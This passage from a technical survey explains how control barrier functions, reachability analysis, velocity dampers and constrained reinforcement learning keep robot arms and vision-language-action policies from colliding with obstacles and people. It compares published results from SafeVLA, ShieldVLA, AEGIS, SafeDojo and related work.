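A program can solve the equation by starting with V equal to ℓ everywhere and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. After the first pass, V is negative in states from which the robot can't avoid a violation at the next step. Further passes add states from which a violation is also unavoidable but takes more steps to occur, until V converges.

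If the cup in the laptop scene can only brake, the solution V is the clearance minus v²/(2a), the same as the braking-aware h. With 0.03 m of clearance and a speed of 0.3 m/s, V is 0.0075 m and the cup can stop in time. With 0.06 m of clearance and a speed of 0.6 m/s, V is −0.03 m and the cup can't stop in time, even though it has twice the clearance.

A filter based on V can leave the policy's actions unchanged until V is about to become negative, then switch to the action that maximises V. This filter intervenes less often than a barrier with a small α, but the switch can be abrupt. Nakamura and colleagues apply the method to a learned representation of camera images to prevent failures such as spills.

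The main obstacle is the amount of computation. The state of a seven-joint arm has 14 numbers, a position and a speed for each joint, so a grid with 20 values for each number would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ points. Avoiding this calculation was one of the original reasons for using barrier functions, according to *Control barrier function based quadratic programs for safety critical systems*. A designer who can find a valid h by hand doesn't need the grid.

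In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains neural networks on reachability solutions in advance, so that a robot can estimate V while it moves. V is never greater than the signed distance, so some of the networks learn only a non-negative correction to subtract from that distance. Even a badly wrong correction can't make a point inside a known obstacle count as safe, but one that is too small can keep the robot from detecting a collision that it can no longer avoid. Derajić tested the networks on ground and flying robots. The most scalable method handles up to 13 state variables, one fewer than a seven-joint arm has.

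### Potential fields and velocity dampers

Khatib's repulsive potential, which grows without limit at an obstacle's surface, is closely related to a barrier. Singletary and colleagues prove that a repulsive potential U of this kind gives a control barrier function for a robot that follows velocity commands exactly:

h = 1/(1 + U) − δ,

where δ is a small positive constant. They also show that the reverse does not hold, so barriers are the more general tool. *A Comparative Study of Artificial Potential Fields and Reciprocal Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2024) makes the connection without converting the potential, by treating it as a "reciprocal" barrier, which tends to infinity at the boundary. Ames and colleagues generally prefer an h that reaches zero there, because it still has a value if the robot ends up outside the safe set.

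The two methods behave differently even when they use the same distance. A potential pushes the robot whenever it is within range of an obstacle. If the cup is 0.04 m from the box and moving parallel to its side, Khatib's potential pushes the cup away at 0.31 m/s, using the constants from the earlier cost table and applying the force directly as a velocity. A barrier filter leaves the motion unchanged because the clearance isn't falling.

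Singletary and colleagues compared a potential field with a barrier filter in a simulation with two obstacles. The potential field worked when its range was 1 m or 0.25 m, but the robot got stuck when the range was 0.5 m and oscillated when it was 0.1 m. With the barrier filter, the robot reached its goal without oscillating at every α they tried. In a test on a real quadrotor, the drone failed to get through a 0.7 m doorway using the potential field, even though the researchers had tuned the field in simulation. It got through using the barrier filter with α left at 1. These results show how the methods differ, but they come from a point robot and a drone, so they don't show how much an arm would gain.

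Robot arms had a method much closer to barriers long before the current theory. Faverjon and Tournassoud introduced the velocity damper in 1987. JRL's *Tasks 1.8.4*, the documentation for a robot control library, uses a version that also predicts the effect of acceleration over the next time step. Without that prediction, the rule is

ḋ ≥ −ξ(d − d_s)/(d_i − d_s),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_s is the distance at which the robot must stop, d_i is the distance at which the damper starts to act and ξ is the speed allowed there. If h = d − d_s and α = ξ/(d_i − d_s), this is exactly the barrier condition. A damper that starts at 0.03 m, stops at zero and has ξ = 0.3 m/s gives the same motion as the laptop filter with α = 10.

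*NEO* (2020) uses velocity dampers to keep arms away from moving obstacles and joint limits. *Demonstrating a Control Framework for Physical Human-Robot Interaction Toward Industrial Applications* (2025) extends them to an arm controlled through joint accelerations. *Collision Avoidance in Model Predictive Control using Velocity Damper* adds the damper to a controller that plans a short way ahead. With an ordinary distance constraint, such a controller tends to move the arm right up to the limit, while the damper also restricts the arm's speed near it.

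None of these methods finds a path around an obstacle. If the cup's target is directly across the laptop, a filter slows the cup as it approaches and then holds it next to the box. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies these unwanted resting points, and also filtered systems that circle forever or drift away without limit. The robot stays safe in all these cases, but it needs a planner or a better policy to finish the task.

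### The separation rule as a barrier

The protective separation distance also fits this form if the designer sets h to the current distance from the person minus the protective separation distance. Without the person and the robot's delay, h is the distance minus the stopping distance, which is the braking-aware function from the laptop scene.

Full braking works here too, because as the arm slows, the protective separation distance shrinks at least as fast as the gap between the person and the arm, provided the person moves no faster than the designer assumed. Once the arm has stopped, the person can still walk up to it and make h negative, which the separation rule permits.

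Parma and colleagues use a less cautious version. Their h is the smallest separation they predict during a worst-case stop, minus a fixed allowance of 0.25 m. They tested two barrier controllers on a simulated UR10e arm that repeated a pick-and-place path near recorded human movements, and compared them with an industrial method that only slows the arm:

| Controller | Laps in 15,000 s | Waypoints reached (%) |
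|---|---|---|
| Industrial speed limit | 41 | 100 |
| Barrier, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.9 |
| Barrier, with limited deviation from the path | 789 | 92.9 |

The barrier probably accounts for only part of the gain. The industrial method assumed a constant human speed, while the barrier controllers used the person's measured movement and could steer around them.

In a test with a real arm and live tracking, h sometimes went negative when the person moved quickly towards the robot. For some of that time the arm was still moving towards the person, because it couldn't reverse immediately. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger allowance for errors in estimating human movement. The arm would then stop earlier and complete fewer of the extra laps.

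A barrier can also enforce the rules for robots that may touch people. *A control barrier function approach for maximizing performance*, by Ferraguti, Bertuletti and colleagues, starts from the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066, which cap the contact speed according to the force each body part can take. For a human arm, the paper uses a force limit of 60 N, a stiffness of 40,000 N/m, and effective masses of 2 kg for the arm and 10 kg for the robot, which give a maximum contact speed of about 0.23 m/s. The barrier lets a UR5 robot move faster than this as long as it can still slow to that speed before contact.

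Ferraguti and colleagues compared two values of α in simulation. With α = 1, the robot made a wide detour around the obstacle representing the person's arm. With α = 15, it followed its planned path closely and could touch the obstacle at almost the maximum contact speed. In experiments with a real arm and a person, they used the more cautious setting.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof concerns the h that the program computes, so it doesn't cover parts missing from the robot model or errors in locating the laptop. The designer can subtract the largest expected location error from h, but must know how large that error can be.

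The filter also needs a model of how an action will change h. If the obstacle moves, the model must include that motion, because a hand approaching at 0.8 m/s lowers h at that rate even when the arm is still. The model must also account for the arm's maximum deceleration, which may be lower when the gripper holds something heavy.

A computer issues commands in steps, so it can't enforce the condition at every instant. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a discrete version, in which the next h must be at least (1 − s) times the current one, with s between 0 and 1. If the robot holds each velocity command for a time Δt, then s = αΔt. At 20 commands a second, α = 10 lets h halve at each step. An α above 20 lets the cup cross the boundary before the next command.

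The robot also has to start in the safe set. Ferraguti and colleagues consider this easy in their setting, because the arm usually starts from rest while the person is out of reach. It is harder if someone can walk up at any time, or if an object comes into view only when the arm is already close to it.

Finally, at least one action must satisfy all the constraints together. For an arm that follows velocity commands exactly, among stationary obstacles, standing still satisfies them all as long as every h is zero or more. Conflicts appear when obstacles move, when the arm has momentum or when it is already in an unsafe state. For example, if the cup's sphere is in the middle of a 0.18 m gap with a required margin of 0.05 m on each side, both values of h are −0.02 m. The two constraints then require the cup to move in opposite directions, so no action satisfies both.

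*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for whether safety limits and actuator limits can conflict, but only for linear systems. *NEO* describes another conflict, in which the optimisation has no solution because it requires the arm to follow its path exactly and an obstacle is in the way.

A filter therefore needs a fallback. When the constraints conflict, Parma and colleagues' path-limited controller brakes as hard as it can. When the solver doesn't finish within its 2 ms time limit, the robot repeats the previous command. This happened in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about once every eight minutes.

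### Costs and barriers side by side

A barrier doesn't replace a distance cost, because the two do different jobs:

| | Distance cost in training | Barrier in a safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | While the policy learns | At every step while the robot runs |
| What it limits | The expected total over an attempt | How fast h falls at each moment |
| Main setting | A weight or a budget | α |
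| Distance needed after training | No | Yes |
| Blocked path | The policy can learn a detour | The robot may stop and stay there |

The weight and α are easy to confuse because both affect how cautious a robot is. If the weight is low, the best policy under the distance cost may be to carry the water over the laptop. Raising α still doesn't allow the cup to enter the box, but it lets the cup get closer before slowing down, and the arm may then be unable to brake in time.

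Nakamura and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated task where a robot had to handle objects in clutter without toppling them. Their reachability-based filter led to fewer failures and unfinished attempts than training with penalties or with a cost budget.

A designer can also use the barrier condition as a training cost, by charging the policy for the amount by which it breaks the condition:

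c = max(0, −ḣ − αh).

In a simulator, ḣ is the change in h between consecutive steps divided by the duration of a step. The barrier cost depends on the robot's motion as well as its position. With α = 1, a cup that approaches at 0.3 m/s from a clearance of 0.14 m has a barrier cost of 0.16, while a hinge cost with a margin of 0.05 m is still zero. If the cup then stops 0.01 m from the box, the barrier cost is zero and the hinge cost is 0.04. A designer has to include a margin in h to penalize a stationary cup for being too close.

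The barrier cost also removes the advantage of rushing towards the box. If the cup approaches at a constant speed v, it accumulates a cost of v/(2α) before contact. With α = 10, this is 0.015 at 0.3 m/s and 0.03 at 0.6 m/s. As with the shortfall cost for people, the policy can't predict the barrier cost from a single image.

If the barrier cost were zero at every step of every attempt, the safety proof would apply to the trained policy, except between steps. Training alone can't guarantee zero cost. But the cost still works when two constraints conflict and leave a filter with no valid action, because a policy can learn to choose the action that violates them least.

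## Can a policy learn from a cost to stay out of forbidden regions?

Training with a safety cost makes violations much rarer, but the policies in the main published experiments still commit some. The training limits the average cost over many attempts, so an occasional attempt can still go badly. Most of the costs researchers have used to train language-following robots penalize collisions rather than proximity, so a robot can pass very close to an object without penalty.

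### Lagrangian training

The usual way to train a policy under a cost budget is Lagrangian training. The learning algorithm keeps a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of attempts and record the reward and cost at every time step.
2. Add up the cost of each attempt and take the average, C.
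3. Compare C with the budget d and change λ to max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η sets how fast the price changes. The price rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under.
4. Adjust the policy so that it more often takes actions that lead to a high reward minus λ times the cost.

In the laptop scene, crossing the zone at 0.25 m/s has a safety cost of 34, and the detour loses 30 points of reward. Crossing is therefore the better choice while λ is below 30/34, or about 0.88. Suppose the budget is 1, η is 0.01, λ starts at zero and the robot always makes the better choice. It crosses in the first three rounds, and each crossing raises λ by 0.33. When λ reaches 0.99, the robot switches to the detour. Each detour lowers λ by 0.01, so after eleven detours crossing is the better choice again. From then on, the robot crosses in one round out of 34, and its average cost equals the budget.

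A real policy changes gradually, which reduces these swings, but Tayal and Nambi list oscillation as a known weakness of the method. λ has an advantage over a fixed weight because it adapts. If the robot learns to cross at 0.5 m/s, which halves the cost to 17, λ keeps rising until it passes 1.76 and the detour is again the better choice.

The cost often comes well after the action that caused it, so the version of PPO-Lagrangian in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* trains one network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost. The cost network can learn that turning towards the laptop leads to a violation a second later.

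### What a budget allows

If a full crossing has a cost of 34, a budget of 1 per attempt allows one crossing in 34 attempts. A robot that makes 100 deliveries a day could carry water over the keyboard about three times a day and stay within its budget.

To allow at most one full crossing in 10,000 attempts, the designer would have to set the budget at 0.0034. Training could hardly enforce such a small budget. If the arm crossed at the permitted rate, about 90% of rounds would contain no crossing, even with 1,000 attempts per round, and the algorithm would lower λ after each of those rounds.

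A budget of zero removes this problem in theory, because λ can then never fall, but in practice programs often cap λ. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on groups of agents, applies a cost when two agents come closer than a set distance. It uses a budget of zero with a capped multiplier, so training pushes collisions toward zero without requiring that they reach it. With a cap of 0.5 in the laptop scene, the penalty for a crossing could never exceed 17 points, so the robot would keep crossing.

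Designers often base the budget on how an existing policy behaves. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) set it at 20% of the cost incurred by a policy trained only for task success. If such a policy crossed the laptop zone on every attempt, the budget would be 6.8, which allows one crossing in every five attempts.

A trained policy may also exceed its cost budget. In a simulated driving test with dense traffic, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports that 39.2% of episodes exceeded a budget of 25, and 31.6% exceeded 100. Even if every other episode had zero cost, the average would have been above 31.6, which is also over budget. In a racing task, no policy completed a single stage of the route, and lower costs mostly reflected less distance travelled. An arm could likewise have zero cost without ever picking up the cup, so its cost is hard to interpret without its success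 rate.

### A tool-aware arm trained on measured distance

Lee and colleagues trained their policy for the Indy7, a six-joint arm that works alongside people. The policy learned from the costs described earlier, including a cost of 1 when a corner of the tool's box comes within 0.025 m of an obstacle. That cost applies only in the carrying mode, not when the tool is working.

The threshold of 0.025 m is half the width of a voxel in the system's map, so it leaves little margin beyond the map's rounding. The program also checks only a box's corners, so an object 0.30 m wide could push into the side of the largest box tested (0.35 m long) and the cost would still be zero.

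The map came from one depth camera beside the table, and the arm often blocked the camera's view. Lee and colleagues trained a network to estimate which voxels are occupied, including hidden ones. The network takes in the camera's depth points, the joint positions and its own previous estimate, so the map can retain a part of the table that the arm has since covered. The network also learned to leave the arm, the gripper and their cables out of the map.

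A second output, the safety critic, estimates the probability of a future violation, with less weight on violations further ahead. While the estimate is below 0.8, a conventional program computes precise joint angles for the requested position, using the policy's output as its starting guess. When the estimate is higher, the policy drives the arm directly. Lee and colleagues trained the policy with a method that penalises costs above their limits instead of adjusting a Lagrange multiplier.

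They compared the system with two controllers in simulation. One used Khatib's potential fields, and the other sampled 4,000 short motions at each step to find a good one. The end effector moved at 0.25 m/s while an obstacle either stood in its way or moved towards its path. Each method had 50 trials per condition:

| Controller | Information about the obstacle | Collisions, stationary (%) | Collisions, 0.2 m/s (%) | Collisions, 0.4 m/s (%) |
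|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential field | True position and shape | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Sampling | True position and shape | 0 | 6 | 56 |
| Potential field | Convex hull of visible points | 16 | 78 | 82 |
| Sampling | Convex hull of visible points | 0 | 50 | 72 |
| Potential field | Learned distance model | 4 | 8 | 38 |
| Sampling | Learned distance model | 0 | 16 | 65 |
| Trained policy | Learned occupancy map | 0 | 6 | 36 |

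The trained policy did about as well as a potential field with a learned distance model. With moving obstacles, they differed by two percentage points, or one trial out of 50. Perception mattered more than the choice between these two controllers. The potential field hit the faster obstacle in 18% of trials when it had the true position, 38% with the learned distance model and 82% with the convex hull, which underestimated the size of partly hidden obstacles.

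A larger simulated test used 20,000 ten-second episodes. In carrying mode, the arm reached its target in 67.3% of them, its body collided in 0.42%, and the tool box broke its limit in 1.31%. When Lee and colleagues trained the whole system from scratch, without first training the perception network, the arm reached its target in 10% of episodes and the tool box broke its limit in 5.03%. The costs were the same, but the policy trained from scratch had not learned to represent the scene well enough to act on them.

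### SafeVLA's costs depend on contact

SafeVLA applies Lagrangian training to a vision-language-action policy for a simulated mobile robot with an arm. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for it, Safety-CHORES, in which the robot finds and picks up objects in computer-generated homes. It has five costs, and the algorithms behind them show what each one detects:

| Cost | What triggers it | How position matters |
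|---|---|---|
| Corner | A collision in a confined space | The program compares reachable and unreachable points nearby |
| Blind spot | A collision with an object that the robot saw earlier but can't see now | Only through what is in view |
| Fragile collection | Contact with a disturbed object in a dense group | Object positions define the group |
| Critical point | Disturbing an unstable object, even indirectly | An object counts as unstable if a light test push moves it |
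| Dangerous equipment | Contact that disturbs a listed object, such as a saw | Not used |

Position helps classify some of these events, but none of the costs rises because the robot is too close to something. Even if the laptop were on the list of dangerous equipment, the robot could carry the water a millimetre above it without adding to any cost. SafeVLA is therefore evidence that a large policy can learn from costs, but not that it can learn to keep a required distance.

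The reduction in cost was large. Zhang and colleagues compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, which trains the same starting policy only for task success, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts the safety costs from the reward:

| Task | SafeVLA: success, cost | FLaRe: success, cost | FLaRe with cost subtracted: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5%, 1.85 | 82.2%, 12.36 | 75.0%, 4.76 |
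| Pick up an object | 92.8%, 0.37 | 91.2%, 7.08 | 91.8%, 7.50 |
| Find and pick up | 63.7%, 8.08 | 60.5%, 43.36 | 45.0%, 18.19 |

On the object-finding task, the budget was 20% of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3. SafeVLA stayed within this budget but still averaged nearly two violations per attempt. During training, the cost usually fell below the budget within about the first million of 15 million steps, and the success rate kept improving afterwards.

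The total of the five costs doesn't show which ones fell. In a separate breakdown, the corner cost fell from 7.79 per attempt with FLaRe to 0.54 with SafeVLA, but the cost for dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. The equipment costs are small, and the difference may be due to chance. But a single budget for the total doesn't penalize touching a saw more than bumping a wall. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their costs don't account for severity, and suggest weighting them.

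The policy also needed training in hazardous scenes. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simple one-room scenes without the hazardous arrangements, its safety cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.85 to 5.01 and its success rate fell to 64.5%. They also ran a pick-up task on a physical two-armed robot, but they reported only demonstrations of it, not measured violation rates.

### ShieldVLA's margin comes from images

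Tayal and Nambi designed ShieldVLA to give the policy a graded warning before contact. For each camera frame, a vision-language model answers a fixed set of questions with scores between 0 and 1. In the Franka arm's reaching task, the questions are about how close the arm is to a cylinder and whether the two overlap. ShieldVLA combines these scores into one severity score.

It then converts severity into a margin using only one label per attempt, which records whether anything unsafe happened. Every frame of an unsafe attempt gets the unsafe label, even frames from before the arm came near the cylinder. A logistic regression estimates the probability p that a frame with a given severity comes from an unsafe attempt, and the margin is ln((1 − p)/p). A frame with p = 0.27 has a margin of about 1, and one with p = 0.88 has a margin of about −2.

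This margin has the same sign convention as the safety function h, but it isn't a measured distance, so a designer can't use it to demand 0.05 m of clearance. *RLMM-Flow* (2026), which trains a mobile robot with an arm, uses measured distances. It models the robot as spheres and applies a quadratic penalty once a sphere enters a buffer around an obstacle, and a large penalty on collision. This requires the obstacles' positions during training, which ShieldVLA's scoring doesn't.

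ShieldVLA also trains a critic, based on reachability theory, to estimate the lowest future margin. For each part of the robot's experience, if the critic rates the policy's action as safe, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training leaves out the reward and pushes the action in the direction the critic rates as safer, with a cost budget still controlling the strength of the push. This switching happens only during training.

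In the reaching task, the cylinder is 16 cm wide and 55 cm high and stands at a random place on the table. Success means reaching the target without a violation. Over 200 simulated attempts, the results were:

| Method | Success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.10 | 45.0 |
| SafeVLA | 0.34 | 13.4 |
| Learned barrier method | 0.29 | 6.8 |
| ShieldVLA with a collision signal | 0.25 | 1.2 |
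| ShieldVLA with the graded margin | 0.45 | 3.5 |

Touching the cylinder ends an attempt, so a cost of 3.5 can't mean 3.5 collisions. The success rate is easier to interpret, and it shows that the best policy failed on more than half its attempts.

The collision signal, which was 1 in safe states and −5 on collision, produced the lowest cost but a much lower success rate than the graded margin. Tayal and Nambi's explanation is that a signal with no gradations makes the gate override the reward too early, so the policy doesn't learn to work near the obstacle. The results were reversed on the find-and-pick-up task from Safety-CHORES, where the collision signal had a higher success rate than the graded margin (0.60 against 0.49) and a higher cost (7.14 against 5.50).

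Tayal and Nambi tested a measured distance only with a simulated car, not with the arm. In the car test, a critic trained on the true distance reached a success rate of 0.38 and a cost of 1.13, compared with 0.32 and 1.3 for the image-based margin. This result favours using the true distance if a designer already knows where the laptop is.

The image scores were weak predictors of contact. In a test on 160 selected frames from a wheeled robot, the best scorer ranked a frame that preceded contact as riskier than a safe one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gate seems to account for much of the benefit. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the gate with a Lagrangian penalty on the same robot, keeping the critic and the scores, success fell from 0.54 to 0.33, while the cost rose only from 6.9 to 7.8.

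### SafeDojo's predicted collisions

Training by trial and error requires many collisions, so nearly all of it happens in simulators. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator with a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action. At each step, a small network estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, and the budget is 0.2.

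At the selected point in training, the predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the robot would stay within a cost limit in deployment. The prediction comes from a network that estimates cost from imagined motion, and both the estimate and the imagined motion can be wrong.

Its tests used the benchmark that Hu and colleagues built for their AEGIS filter. With obstacles near the target object, the policy completed 64.5% of tasks, but only 53.25% without touching an obstacle, so in about 11% of attempts it completed the task but had a collision. SafeVLA completed 45% of tasks without a collision. When the obstacles were further away but in the robot's path, an arrangement that was not in the training data, the two methods were almost equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%.

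SafeDojo adjusts the multiplier automatically, but its starting value still strongly affected the results. On one task, collision-free success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training used only 20 to 100 policy updates. If the cost is 0.1 over budget, each update raises the multiplier by 0.005, so 20 updates raise it by 0.1. A designer with a short training run therefore still has to choose the starting value by experiment.

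SafeDojo also learns only from whether contact occurred. *SafeDojo* names the missing information about obstacle proximity and contact force as a limitation.

### Why a learned limit is not a hard limit

Hu and colleagues object that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and that nothing in the finished policy enforces a boundary. The results above support this objection, since all the trained policies still committed violations.

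However, hard limits in a filter don't automatically give better results. *VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves a vision-language-action policy unchanged and trains a small second policy to modify its motion. The second policy receives the planned path, the joint positions and each obstacle's position and size. During training, it receives a penalty of 1 for colliding or breaking a spatial constraint. It trains first without obstacles, then with stationary ones and finally with moving ones.

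Across Zou and colleagues' six simulated settings, the arm completed 52.8% of tasks without a collision using the learned policy, compared with 23.7% for the best safety baseline, a version of Hu and colleagues' filter. Most of this gain came from finishing more tasks. The arm still collided in 8% to 34% of attempts, depending on the setting. The average was 21%, compared with 26% and 29% for two versions of the filter. When the arm had to pick up a cube among stationary obstacles, it collided slightly more often with the learned policy than with the filters.

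A policy also needs information about where the forbidden region is. A policy that receives only images can learn to associate an invisible zone above a laptop with the laptop, but if the designer later forbids an empty part of the table, the images won't show the change. Zou and colleagues' second policy takes boxes as input, so a designer could in principle enter a box around empty space, although their tests used physical obstacles.

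None of these experiments trained a vision-language-action policy with measured clearance as its cost and a limit on the total. Lee and colleagues came closest to requiring a set distance, but their arm follows target positions instead of language. The experiments therefore don't show whether a language-following policy would learn to stay at least 0.05 m from a marked box, or how often it would fail.

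Showing that failures are very rare would take far more attempts than most of these studies ran. Lee and colleagues' policy had no collisions in its 50 trials with a stationary obstacle, but at 95% confidence its true collision rate could still be almost 6%. Establishing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a collision, and the result would apply only to scenes like those in the test.

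## How well do distance-based filters protect vision-language-action policies?

On SafeLIBERO, the benchmark that most studies of these filters use, one filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17% to 69%, and a later one that protects the whole arm reached 91%. But the robot often fails to finish its task after a filter moves it off its path. In a test that applied filtering and retraining separately to the same policy, filtering prevented more collisions, but the retrained policy completed more tasks safely.

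### How AEGIS corrects an action

Hu and colleagues designed AEGIS to protect one obstacle per task. It works in five steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the single object most likely to get in the robot's way, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector, GroundingDINO, finds that object in the image and draws a box around it.
3. Depth readings from two cameras turn the contents of the box into points in space. The program removes points outside the workspace, then the 20% that are farthest from the centre, and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
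4. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. A second ellipsoid, extending 0.06, 0.12 and 0.11 m from its centre along its three axes, encloses the gripper.
5. Twenty times a second, the filter applies the barrier condition to the policy's command, with α = 10 per second.

The first four steps run once, at the start of an attempt, so AEGIS treats the obstacle as stationary. The correction takes about 0.36 ms, less than 2% of the control cycle.

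To calculate h, the program places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and measures the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If h is positive, the plane separates the two. Suppose a gripper sphere of radius 0.06 m and an obstacle sphere of radius 0.26 m have their centres 0.50 m apart. A plane that touches the gripper at the point nearest the obstacle gives h = 0.18 m, which is the true gap, but one that touches it 30 degrees to the side gives only 0.11 m. The program therefore keeps moving the point of contact to make h larger, which avoids unnecessary corrections.

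### Results on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The tasks come from four suites. Spatial tasks vary where the object starts, Goal tasks vary where it has to go, Object tasks vary which object the robot picks up, and most Long tasks require two placements in a row. Each task has a Level I version, with an obstacle near the target object, and a Level II version, with an obstacle in the robot's path. Running each of the 32 scenarios 50 times gives 1,600 episodes.

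*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the benchmark's code records a collision when the obstacle's movements along the three axes add up to more than 1 mm. The code can therefore fail to record a collision when the gripper brushes against the obstacle, and can record one when the gripper pushes another object into the obstacle.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on π0.5, a vision-language-action policy from the company Physical Intelligence. These are the results when the filter could correct both position and rotation:

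| Suite | Collision-free, no filter (%) | Collision-free, AEGIS (%) | Task success, no filter (%) | Task success, AEGIS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Goal | 20.0 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 82.8 |
| Object | 18.0 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Long | 16.5 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 46.3 |
| Average | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |

Avoiding collisions helped with most tasks because the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle, which then blocked the target. On the Long tasks, however, success fell by 8 percentage points.

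In a second test, the policy and filter controlled only the gripper's position. Collision-free episodes rose from 18.7% to 77.9% and task success from 50.9% to 68.1%. Most SafeLIBERO tasks involve reaching down from above, so the robot often doesn't need to rotate the gripper.

The two averages don't show how often the robot finished a task without a collision. With full actions, that rate could be anywhere from 36.4% to 67.5%. When Agarwal reran AEGIS with a different model to name the obstacle, the rate was 49.8%, compared with 15.1% for the unfiltered policy.

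### Why the proof did not prevent every collision

Hu and colleagues' proof holds only if AEGIS has chosen the right object and the ellipsoids completely enclose the object and the gripper. With full actions, about 31% of episodes still had a collision. The researchers give four main reasons:

- The vision-language model can name the wrong object.
- The detector or depth measurements can put the object in the wrong place.
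- Trimming the points can make the object too small. The farthest 20% may include a mug's handle or the neck of a bottle.
- The filter protects only the gripper, so another part of the arm can hit the obstacle.

They don't report how many collisions each problem caused, but later tests help to separate them. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave AEGIS the correct obstacle label in every episode, and 27% of episodes still had a collision. Wrong names clearly weren't the main problem, but the difference from 31% doesn't measure their effect, because the later tests also changed the control rate and how collisions were counted.

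Agarwal measured the effects of location errors and unprotected links. The tests used the same policy and type of barrier on all 1,600 episodes, with these collision rates:

| Parts protected | Obstacle estimated from cameras (%) | Exact obstacle geometry (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 31.3 | 21.9 |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.2 | 14.4 |

Exact geometry had a larger effect than protecting more of the arm, and neither was enough alone. Even with both, one episode in seven had a collision. The elbow and upper arm were still unprotected, and the filter had to estimate how the wrist and forearm would move because the policy commands only the gripper. When no command satisfied every constraint, Agarwal's program executed the policy's original command.

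AEGIS also ignores held objects, so part of a bowl can stick out of the ellipsoid it uses to represent the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter covers the surface of the whole arm with sample points and adds more around whatever the gripper is holding. These extra points raised the share of collision-free episodes from 76.7% to 91.2%. Wilkinson and colleagues measured 73.0% for AEGIS, not much lower than their own filter without the extra points.

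Wilkinson and colleagues' program computes h by solving Poisson's equation over the free space around the robot, rather than using distance directly. The solution is a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive everywhere else in that space. This one function covers all the obstacles the sensors detect, so the program doesn't have to choose the most important obstacle.

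Filters can also make the remaining collisions less severe. In Agarwal's tests, the unfiltered policy moved the obstacle by a median of 148 mm. When the filter protected the wrist and forearm, the median for the remaining collisions was 33 mm.

### How corrections take the policy outside its training data

A policy that learns by imitation has examples only of the situations in its demonstrations. Suppose every demonstration carried the cup 0.20 m above the table, but the filter pushes it above 0.40 m to clear the laptop. The camera images no longer resemble the training images, and no demonstration shows how to get back down. This mismatch between the training data and the situations the policy meets in use is called distribution shift. Hu and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a robot that avoided the obstacle, often by moving unusually high, but then behaved erratically and didn't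 reach its goal.

Generating actions in chunks adds to the problem. In Agarwal's tests, π0.5 generated ten actions from one set of images. If the filter changes the first action, the other nine are still based on the original plan.

Agarwal found that the robot avoided a collision but failed its task in 1.5% of episodes without a filter and 21.9% with the filter that protected the gripper, wrist and forearm. That filter raised the share of collision-free episodes by 58 percentage points, but 20 of those points came from episodes in which the robot failed its task.

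Protecting more of the robot can leave more tasks unfinished. On the Object tasks, Wilkinson and colleagues' whole-arm filter avoided collisions in 94.2% of episodes, but the robot succeeded in only 39.0%, compared with 49.5% without a filter and 68.2% with AEGIS. In some failures, the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter kept it from touching. In others, it needed a longer detour than it could plan. Across all four suites, the two filters had similar safe success rates, 52.1% for the whole-arm filter and 54.4% for AEGIS.

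Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, found a much larger effect in three simulated tasks with a ball moving across the table. They used diffusion policies, which generate a chunk of actions by gradually refining random noise. The policies succeeded in 91% of attempts without a filter but only 4% with a barrier filter.

Their alternative was to slow or stop the arm without changing its path. This raised success to 69% when the arm had to stop before any contact, and to 72% when it could make gentle contact. The policy's inputs included images and joint angles but no speeds, so moving slowly didn't create unfamiliar inputs. But braking works only if the obstacle eventually moves away.

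The drop to 4% is much worse than anything in the SafeLIBERO results, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the policy and task. Römer and colleagues trained each policy on 200 demonstrations of a single task, which may have left it little ability to recover.

### Using the policy's attention to find the target

The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the object that the robot is trying to reach and treats every other object as an obstacle, so obstacles don't need to be named.

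The filter finds the target from the policy's attention. Networks such as π0.5 contain many attention heads, each of which calculates how much weight to give different parts of the input. Park and colleagues recorded all the heads during four episodes and found a few that put most of their weight on the object the robot was about to pick up, and later on the place where it would put the object down. The filter uses one of these heads.

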